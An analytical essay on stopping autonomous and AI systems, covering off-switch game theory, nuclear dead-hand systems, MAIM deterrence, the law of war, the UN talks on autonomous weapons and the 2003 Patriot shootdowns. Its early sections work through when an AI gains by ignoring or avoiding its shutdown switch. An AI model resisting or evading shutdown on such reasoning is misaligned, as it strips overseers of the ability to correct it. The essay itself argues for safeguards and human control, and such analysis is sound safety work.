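Sensitivity here means how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. Someone who presses the switch at random has a sensitivity of zero, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for that person's decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

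A designer might respond by making the robot very uncertain, so that it always asks. But then it does less useful work, and the loss is greater when it has more options. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it has others, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot's decision to wait depends on its confidence in its own judgement and in the human's.

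### A switch that the enemy can press

The published game has no enemy. It compares a human's decision with a random failure, such as a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the action is good. A forged stop command can be worse than a random failure, because an enemy would send it to stop an action that helps the robot's owner. The calculation below extends the model and isn't part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work.

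Suppose that when the action is good, an enemy can force a stop with probability s. When the action is bad, the human stops it anyway, so the enemy has no effect in that case. Waiting is now worth 8(1 − s), and acting at once is still worth 4. Waiting is better only if s is below 0.5.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, gains G when it is good and costs L when it is bad, waiting beats acting at once if

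s < (1 − p)L / (pG).

With the same gain of 10 and loss of 20, the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting with no enemy | Waiting wins if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | about 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.002 |

The robot has less reason to defer when it is more confident or when stop commands might be forged. At 98 percent confidence, it gains only 0.4 by asking, and a 5 percent chance that a stop command is forged is enough to cancel that gain.

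If the robot treats silence as a stop, an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal, without forging anything. Jajcay's drone team lost 31 percent of its flights to enemy jamming. With s at 0.31, a robot that was 80 percent confident would still wait for permission, but one that was 90 percent confident would not.

A robot that ignores the switch for this reason may be serving its owner well if its estimates are right. The Strategic Air Command reasoned similarly when it rejected destruct devices for missiles. But suppose s is 0.1 and the robot is 98 percent confident when it should be 80 percent confident. It estimates that acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 8.82, so it acts. At 80 percent confidence, the correct values are 4 for acting and 7.2 for waiting.

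An overestimate of s does similar damage, and an enemy could cause one deliberately. If the robot learns from experience how common forgeries are, a flood of crude fakes might make it distrust all stop commands. It could then ignore real ones, even if it had rejected every fake and the enemy had blocked no messages.

Designers can give the robot more reason to defer. Authentication does this by reducing s, and it also protects the robot from the enemy. Estimating the harm of a mistake realistically helps too. If that harm is 200 instead of 20, perhaps because the target might be a bus, a robot that is 98 percent confident should wait as long as s is below about 0.41.

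### When the fault is in the system's values

Carey's main objection to the off-switch game is that programmers may make mistakes. The game assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way, so that it treats a human's command to stop as evidence that its action is bad. But people usually want a shutdown button for when something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the part of the system that interprets the command.

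Carey works through a case where a risky action gains 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and a safe one gains 1. Only the human knows which outcome the risky action will have. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the AI scores the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty system scores the risky action at either 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can hope to gain.

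Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to follow it. A faulty system can treat the human as a reliable source and still draw the wrong conclusion. The human's command may convince it that the action will have the outcome it scores at 54, which gives it even less reason to stop.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, whatever it has calculated. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This gains 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the system works properly and loses nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues more generally that programmers should only need to get one small, verified piece of software right, rather than everything the system calculates about human values.

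This still fails if the system can avoid situations where it would receive the command. In another version of the example, the faulty system avoids the button because doing so gives it a higher expected score. A large reward for shutting down would prevent this, but a properly working system would then shut down too and do no useful work.

Carey's small verified module resembles a chemical plant's separate emergency shutdown system. Separation matters even more for a system that might plan around its switch, because the switch has to be somewhere the system can't alter. On a crewed vehicle, a cyber-defence agent could have a switch that cuts power to its computer without relying on any software the agent controls. If the crew used it, they would lose the agent's protection and anything else running on that computer. A drone has nobody aboard to press a switch, so its designers would need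 a separate receiver or a timer that the main software can't reset.

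## Weapons made irrevocable on purpose

Governments usually give up the ability to stop a weapon in order to gain something else, such as protection from jamming. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that being unable to stop can itself be an advantage. If carrying out a threat would be disastrous for the country that made it, the enemy may expect that country's leaders to back down. The enemy has less reason to expect this if the leaders are unable to back down.

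### When it helps to have no choice

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy may keep advancing because it expects the army to retreat. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight, and the enemy then has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a clash.

Nuclear retaliation raises the same problem. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying the enemy's, so the enemy might doubt that it would retaliate. A machine that retaliates automatically could remove that doubt, but only under four conditions.

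The enemy has to know about the threat before committing itself to attack. Schelling (1980) notes that a threat made after that can't deter the enemy and only makes the disaster certain.

The enemy also has to believe the threat. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling thought such displays could have some effect, but suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington. A country can make its threat more believable by leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", because the enemy will expect it to use any visible loophole.

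The threat has to be conditional. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes that stopping will save him. If the enemy expects an attack anyway, it has a reason to strike first. A machine that might launch by accident makes the enemy less sure that holding back will keep it safe.

Finally, the machine has to detect correctly whether the enemy has crossed the line. Schelling recommends tying threats to visible acts rather than intentions, but sensors can misread visible acts too. The enemy's leaders also need control over their own forces, or one disobedient officer could set off the machine.

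A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a 30-day crisis carries a 5 percent chance of an enemy attack, and a credible automatic threat would reduce this to 2 percent. If the machine has a one in 1,000 chance each day of launching by mistake, the chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis is about 3 percent. This cancels the benefit of the threat, and leaves the owner worse off if the attack it deters would have been conventional. If the enemy doesn't know the machine exists, the 3 percent risk remains and there is no deterrence to offset it.

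In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would.

In a survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second public survey dropped the statement that the computer would have the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

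A third survey covered 117 Members of Parliament. Automation reduced their support for defying Russia by about nine points, but they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent with or without it. This fits poorly with Schelling's reasoning that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate, or thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from an automated threat.

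In the surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to convince its enemy, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a government would be unlikely to hand over the source code, because it might reveal a weakness. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to pretend that they have automated their weapons.

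### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the closest real example. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If that link was gone, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then fly over the surviving missile bases and broadcast the order to attack.

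The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says Perimeter lay nearly dormant until a high official activated it in a crisis. It was fail-deadly because losing contact with Moscow moved it closer to an attack, though a lost link alone wasn't enough to trigger one.

Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, told The Independent that the sensors would activate the rockets automatically. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes one man in the bunker with a launch button. According to a 2009 account on Daily Kos, there were three or four duty officers with a checklist, and Soviet planners designed a version without a crew but rejected it as too dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from interviews that former officers and designers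 gave years later, so the presence of a crew is better supported than its size.

It is also uncertain whether Perimeter ever entered service. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that some former Soviet officials said it never did. According to Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that it still functions and that Russia has improved it. But he added that by the time it acted, only missiles that had survived the enemy's first strike would be left to launch.

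The best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984. American intelligence observed the Soviets launch a communications rocket and a remotely fired SS-18 missile 40 minutes apart. This is good evidence that the rockets could pass on an order, but it is not evidence about the sensors or the crew.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and so gave up most of its value as a threat. Former senior American officials told Thompson they had never heard of it. When he described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

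In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives two reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. First, they feared that the United States might find a way to disable it. The Strategic Air Command had objected to destruct devices out of the same fear, with the sides reversed. Second, the Soviets built Perimeter partly to deter themselves, so only their own leadership had to know about it. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack with the "highest" confidence, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Perimeter could have helped a leader to wait in such a case.

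Perimeter was therefore a poor example of Schelling's kind of commitment, because the Americans mostly didn't know about it and the officers in the bunker could have refused to launch. The officers' ability to refuse would have weakened the threat if the Americans had known about it, but it also meant that someone could stop a mistaken launch.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an automated system for the United States, mainly because they worried that the president might not have time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine about 15, but new hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive in six.

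Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose a suitable response from that set and direct American forces to carry it out. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

A system meant to respond before a missile arrives in six minutes would also act on weaker evidence than Perimeter required. Perimeter waited for signs of a nuclear explosion, so a false warning like the one in 1983 could not have triggered it by itself. The faster system would have to act before anything explodes, when it may have only the kind of evidence that Petrov rejected and no officer in a bunker to question it.

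Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American Dead Hand should "remain a dead issue". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects to AI launch decisions more generally, because an enemy could manipulate the data the system receives and because no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin partly conceded the lack of data. They wrote that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that nuclear war allows no such practice.

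They also discussed alternatives, including forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, which Schwartz and Horowitz favour. If enough missiles can survive, for example on trucks or submarines, the president doesn't have to decide within six minutes. Such a force would be expensive, and Lowther and McGiffin point out that many Americans would die in the first strike and the country's leaders might be among them. But a machine that retaliates faster wouldn't save those people either, unless the enemy knew about it and was deterred.

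### Promises of human control

American policy has moved the other way. The 2022 National Defense Strategy says a human will remain "in the loop" for any decision to use, or stop using, a nuclear weapon. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

In late 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments used the same sentence about this in their accounts of the meeting. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* regarded that as a success but wouldn't call it an agreement. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Britain and France have also made public commitments of some kind, but that Russia has not.

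The phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify how much control a person must have. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. Even Perimeter might have complied, since an officer had to launch the rockets, and so would a system that gives an officer six minutes to decide and a screen recommending retaliation.

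Schwartz and Horowitz want a treaty against automated launch, backed by laws in each country, but they think other countries would find compliance extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. A treaty would still discourage governments from openly threatening automatic retaliation, and they can't intimidate anyone with a threat they have to keep secret.

### Weapons that outlast a war

A weapon nobody can stop may help prevent a war, but it makes a war harder to end. Schelling distinguishes between deterring an enemy and compelling it to do something, such as withdraw. To compel an enemy, a country often has to hurt it until it complies. If the country can't stop, the enemy gains nothing by complying. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet merchant ships were sailing towards an American naval blockade, and Moscow could still turn them back by radio. Without that link, they would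 have run into the blockade whatever Moscow decided.

Armies with autonomous weapons could face this problem at the start of a ceasefire. Suppose one side has 200 drones searching for targets when the ceasefire begins, and each has a 5 percent chance of missing the recall order. About ten will keep searching. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, so a dishonest commander could order a few extra attacks and blame lost communications. Jamming that cut off a whole group of drones would make the number even less predictable. The side under attack might be doing the jamming, and so blocking the order that could save its own soldiers.

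With radar and observers, each side may detect the other's drones taking off, crossing the front or flying home. But neither side can readily confirm that the other sent an encrypted recall order, or that an armed drone waiting beside a road has accepted it. Inspectors could examine the software on a few drones, but they might learn how to defeat the rest, or the rest might run different software.

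Schelling generally advises that when people can't check a promise, they may have to bargain over something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. A ceasefire could ban launches from midnight and then allow a waiting period slightly longer than the drones can fly. If the drones can stay up for six hours, an attack at 8 a.m. can't come from one launched before midnight. During the wait, both sides could stop jamming agreed frequencies so that recall orders get through.

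Both sides would have to put up with several hours of possible attacks without retaliating. Timers that end a weapon's permission to attack would shorten the wait, but each side would have to trust the other's description of them. A drone that has landed to wait for a target may stay dangerous much longer than one in flight, so the parties would need to exchange the locations of landed drones, as they do with mines.

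### Deterring AI projects by threatening to disable them

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a kind of deterrence that works only if states can stop each other's machines. They argue that if one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals' survival is in danger, because the state could lose control of the AI or use it against them. They expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to attempt it.

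Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Rivals could disrupt an AI project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical attacks on its facilities.

MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive one. A state that hardens its data centres against interruption therefore weakens MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only ballistic missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation.

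Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the project succeeded, 5 by attempting sabotage and 60 by launching missiles, counting the risk of war. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, a rival that tries sabotage first and launches missiles only if that fails expects to lose 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17. If hardening the project against sabotage reduces the success rate to 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59, hardly better than launching missiles at once. If the rival would instead lose 120 by launching missiles, it would rather let the project succeed, so after hardening it has no effective threat left. Depending on how much the rival fears war, hardening can lead to a missile attack or to the end of deterrence.

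Laboratories nevertheless have good reasons to harden their projects. Criminals may try to steal a model's weights or take over the computers it runs on. The usual protections, such as vetting staff and cutting network connections, also keep out foreign saboteurs. A government that wants to reassure its rivals by leaving a data centre open to their sabotage can't easily do so without exposing it to other attackers too.

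Military escalation is a danger even without hardening, because a state may retaliate for an attack on its data centre. But *Against racing to AGI* credits MAIM with slowing down both sides, so it doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing.

MAIM also has trouble meeting Schelling's conditions. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equally clear sign that a project is close to superintelligence, and companies train ordinary commercial models on the same kinds of chips. A rival may therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long for proof. Covert sabotage is also a weak warning, since engineers may blame a failed training run on their own mistakes. Even a successful attack may delay a project by only a few months if the project has copies of its weights elsewhere.

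## Who may stop a military system

The law of war specifies when an attack must stop, but not who must stop it. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The preceding clause applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Because this one does not specify who must act, lawyers generally read it as covering anyone able to call the attack off, including the pilot who sees the target.

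The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as customary law, which would still require them to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military considerations.

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge near Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train ran onto the bridge just before the bomb hit. The crew then came round and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal thought that whoever was steering the first bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and it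 did not fault that strike. Its members disagreed about whether the second strike was reckless, but they recommended no investigation.

### A weapon that nobody can recall

If the person steering the bomb had been unable to turn it, there would have been nothing to review after its release. Governments disagree about whether a weapon that cannot be redirected after release is acceptable, and they argued about it during a week of UN talks that began on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of those talks.

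Finland's delegate said that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. On this view, the duty to cancel ends at that point. For example, if an artillery crew's decision to fire was sound, the crew breaks no rule when a school bus pulls up near the target while the shell is in the air.

Norway objected to wording from the group's chair that seemed to treat a decision before launch as enough. Norway considers such a decision enough only in some cases. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which Norway takes to mean reassessing the attack as circumstances change. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. Pakistan added that care differs from capacity. If the rule demands only care, a diligent commander complies with it whatever the weapon can do.

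The ICRC took a position between these, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Under this view, a commander who can't recall a drone could compensate by restricting where and how long it flies and what it may hit.

The comparison with artillery works for short flights. If a target has a 1 percent chance each minute of becoming unlawful, the risk is below 1 percent for a shell that flies for 45 seconds but about 47 percent for a drone that flies for 64 minutes. The drone's owner can hardly claim that the decision at launch settled whether the strike would be lawful.

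Article 57 also requires those planning an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. So even if nobody can cancel an attack in progress, a commander may have broken the law earlier by choosing a drone without a receiver when one with an optical fibre was available and would have worked. A commander who had no fibre-optic drone, or whose pilots would have died trying to get within range, has a good defence. This seems the most reasonable way to apply the duty to weapons that nobody can recall, because it doesn't fault an artillery crew for firing shells it can't call back, and it still gives armies a reason not to remove recall just to save money.

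Finland suggested that a weapon's own software could abort an attack after people have lost the ability to. This could save lives, but only in situations that its designers taught it to recognise. It also doesn't transfer the duty. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that the law of war imposes obligations on states and people and not on machines. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

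### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack or to be able to recall each weapon.

It does require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement" or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link can't get input, so its software has to end the attack by itself. The controls must also give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions".

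Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. A separate rule forbids those on uncrewed vehicles to choose new targets if they lose communications. The Bumblebee drone that hit the warehouse at Borysivka would have complied with this rule if it had been American, because its pilot had already selected the building.

American policy sets stricter rules for a drone that searches for its own targets. Senior officials must generally review it before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The policy therefore applies less scrutiny to some weapons because an operator can intervene, but officials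 can still approve a weapon that lacks this safeguard.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, include one called "governable", which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The advisory board's draft included the words "human or automated disengagement", but the Pentagon omitted them and did not specify who should have this power. The principle is also narrower than Article 57 because it covers only unintended behaviour. A drone diving on a truck whose crew has just surrendered is doing what its designers intended, so its behaviour may comply with the principle even though the attack is unlawful.

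The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, extends similar but legally non-binding commitments to more than 50 countries. The February 2023 version said that states should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. The November version made this only an example of an appropriate safeguard, saying that states should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The declaration doesn't say who in a state should do this.

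Of these documents, only the directive gives the controls to a particular person, the trained operator. None gives a supplier any say.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Under the December 2025 draft from the treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), states should make sure that someone can deactivate these weapons promptly "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The draft placed the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" but did not specify which rank has the power to deactivate them.

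A drone with a self-destruct timer but no receiver would satisfy that clause because of the "and/or". This might be a reasonable design for a ten-minute flight, but nobody could carry out the duty to cancel during those ten minutes.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, urged states to keep the text's provision on the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also called for the control measures to stay at their existing level of detail. In the debate, the ICRC pointed out that the demand was already modest, because users must only be able to deactivate the weapon and need not do so. Ukraine, which depends on such weapons more than almost any other country, supported keeping the list of measures and traced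 similar rules to the Hague agreements of 1907.

China proposed softer wording, that deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "should be incorporated as needed" during development. Its delegate noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Israel and Canada objected to treating the whole list of measures as obligations. Israel considered them practical tools that might help in some circumstances.

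The sharpest disagreement was over an Irish proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, because a threat can arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland wanted to delete the reference to the whole operation. Norway had answered Singapore that people need only be able to act on a judgement whenever the law requires one, and that the sentence didn't demand constant direct control. But if the law can require a judgement at any point in a long flight, Norway's reading comes close to requiring a link throughout the flight.

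Delegates also disagreed over whether to keep the phrase "human judgement and control" from earlier drafts or adopt the chair's alternative, "control and human judgment". Israel supported the alternative, objecting that the earlier wording suggested continuing control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan warned that a reader could take "control" on its own to include a machine controlling itself. The United States had argued in 2025 that the combined phrase was new and not a requirement of the law of war, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records.

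The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with the inverted wording, but some states made large concessions to reach it. The day before, the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria later complained of important deletions and fundamental last-minute changes, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it permits a weapon to navigate and protect itself autonomously within limits that a person has authorised.

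The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure had also forced the cancellation of several meetings that week.

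The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. No treaty currently requires specifically that an autonomous weapon have a way of being stopped.

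A more basic criticism of the drafts is that they assume a weapon will obey a stop command. The December draft calls in general terms for testing a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it does not specifically require testing whether the weapon still accepts a deactivation command under jamming, after damage or when stopping conflicts with its programmed goal. The later draft that the ICRC describes requires a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be predictable and reliable, but a weapon could perform all three reliably and still not respond to a stop command. Turkey's understanding makes this more pressing, because defences against enemy interference may also block the owner's commands. The drafts offer some protection by barring a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits, but that rule does not cover a stop command that never reaches the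 weapon.

The ICRC has proposed that these weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would help even if the stop fails, because a tank usually remains a lawful target, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by noon. Norway and several others wanted to limit the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone authorises it again. With a limit of one, a drone could still hit the wrong truck, but it could not attack again without new authorisation.

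### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had the authority to hold their fire. The system still shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, descending towards them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

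The British board of inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on general threats rather than on those in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

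The next day an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar and disabled it, without hurting anyone. It turned out to belong to a Patriot battery.

On 2 April a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the missile was real. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

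In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

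Those numbers show why trusting the system was dangerous. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. If it mistook one in 1,000, about 82 percent would be wrong. A crew who knew only that the software identified aircraft correctly 99.9 percent of the time would not know how often its missile warnings were wrong.

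Hesitating can also kill people. In 1991 an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a software error kept a Patriot from tracking it. A crew who held their fire on 23 March would have risked their own lives on the assumption that the object coming towards them was an aircraft.

### What makes authority usable

The Patriot crews had a working control and permission to use it, but they lacked information that would have given them a reason to. Their display showed that the system had classified the object as a missile, but they needed to see the evidence for that classification and what else the object could be. A separate source, such as a list of the flights due to return that hour, might have helped, whereas a second screen repeating the same classification would not have.

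They also had little time. If a question takes 20 seconds to reach headquarters and the answer takes another 20 to come back, an officer there has only 20 seconds of the crew's minute to think. The same problem arises in choosing targets. Claude helped generate 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, so an officer working round the clock with the power to remove any of them from the list would have had an average of 86 seconds for each.

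The third need is a channel that delivers the order and a system that responds to it as expected. The battery near Kuwait had a weak link to its headquarters. In the F/A-18 case the order got through, but the system responded in a way the officer hadn't intended. Crews therefore have to practise in the mode they will use in combat, because a drill in manual mode would not have revealed that problem.

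Finally, people who stop a system in good faith need protection if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that firing on a friendly aircraft and failing to fire on a real missile are equally bad. A crew should then hold fire if they think the target is probably friendly. But if they expect nine times as much blame for wrongly holding fire as for wrongly following the software, they protect themselves best, even without orders to defer to it, by firing unless they are at least 90 percent sure the target is friendly.

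Military law also favors obedience. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. Petrov correctly judged the 1983 Soviet missile warning to be false, but he received a reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a crew who risk nothing by holding fire may leave a city undefended. An inquiry could instead judge a mistaken stop by what the person knew at the time, and as leniently as it would judge a mistaken shot. Armies would have to announce this beforehand, because a crew with one minute to decide won't be reassured by a fair hearing that nobody has promised them.

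A person with formal authority can use it properly only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 66% of the time.

### Operator, commander or political leadership

| Who holds the power | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ending a single attack within seconds | Trusts the display, or stops something whose purpose only headquarters knows |
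| Commander | Suspending a unit or a type of weapon after a pattern of errors | The order arrives too late or not at all |
| Political leadership | Ending a campaign or banning a kind of use | Knows little about individual attacks and may delay for political reasons |

Only the operator can act within a minute, so nobody could stop a fast attack if only someone higher had the power to do so. But operators know little about what is happening elsewhere. The crew who shot down the Tornado couldn't have known about a similar near miss at another battery. A commander who hears of two such incidents within a day can order every battery to hold its fire against that type of target. A commander's mistake also has wider effects, since a wrong order may keep all the batteries from firing when they should.

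Political leaders answer to the public for the war, and only they can agree to a ceasefire. They are a poor choice for stopping individual attacks. Requiring an operator to get a minister's permission to abort prevents mistaken stops but makes most necessary ones impossible. Ministers can do more by setting limits before a war starts, for instance by naming areas where no autonomous weapon may attack.

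These powers can coexist. The operator could end any single attack without asking permission, the commander could suspend a weapon across the force, and the political leadership could withdraw it altogether. Restarting should require approval from someone of at least the same rank as whoever ordered the stop, or an operator could quietly undo a commander's suspension. If the link to headquarters fails, operators should keep the power to stop attacks, even if they lose permission to begin new ones.

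The rules must also specify in advance who acts when an automatic stop fails. Confusion about who should act delayed OpenAI's staff in September 2026, and a Patriot crew would have had far less time to resolve it.

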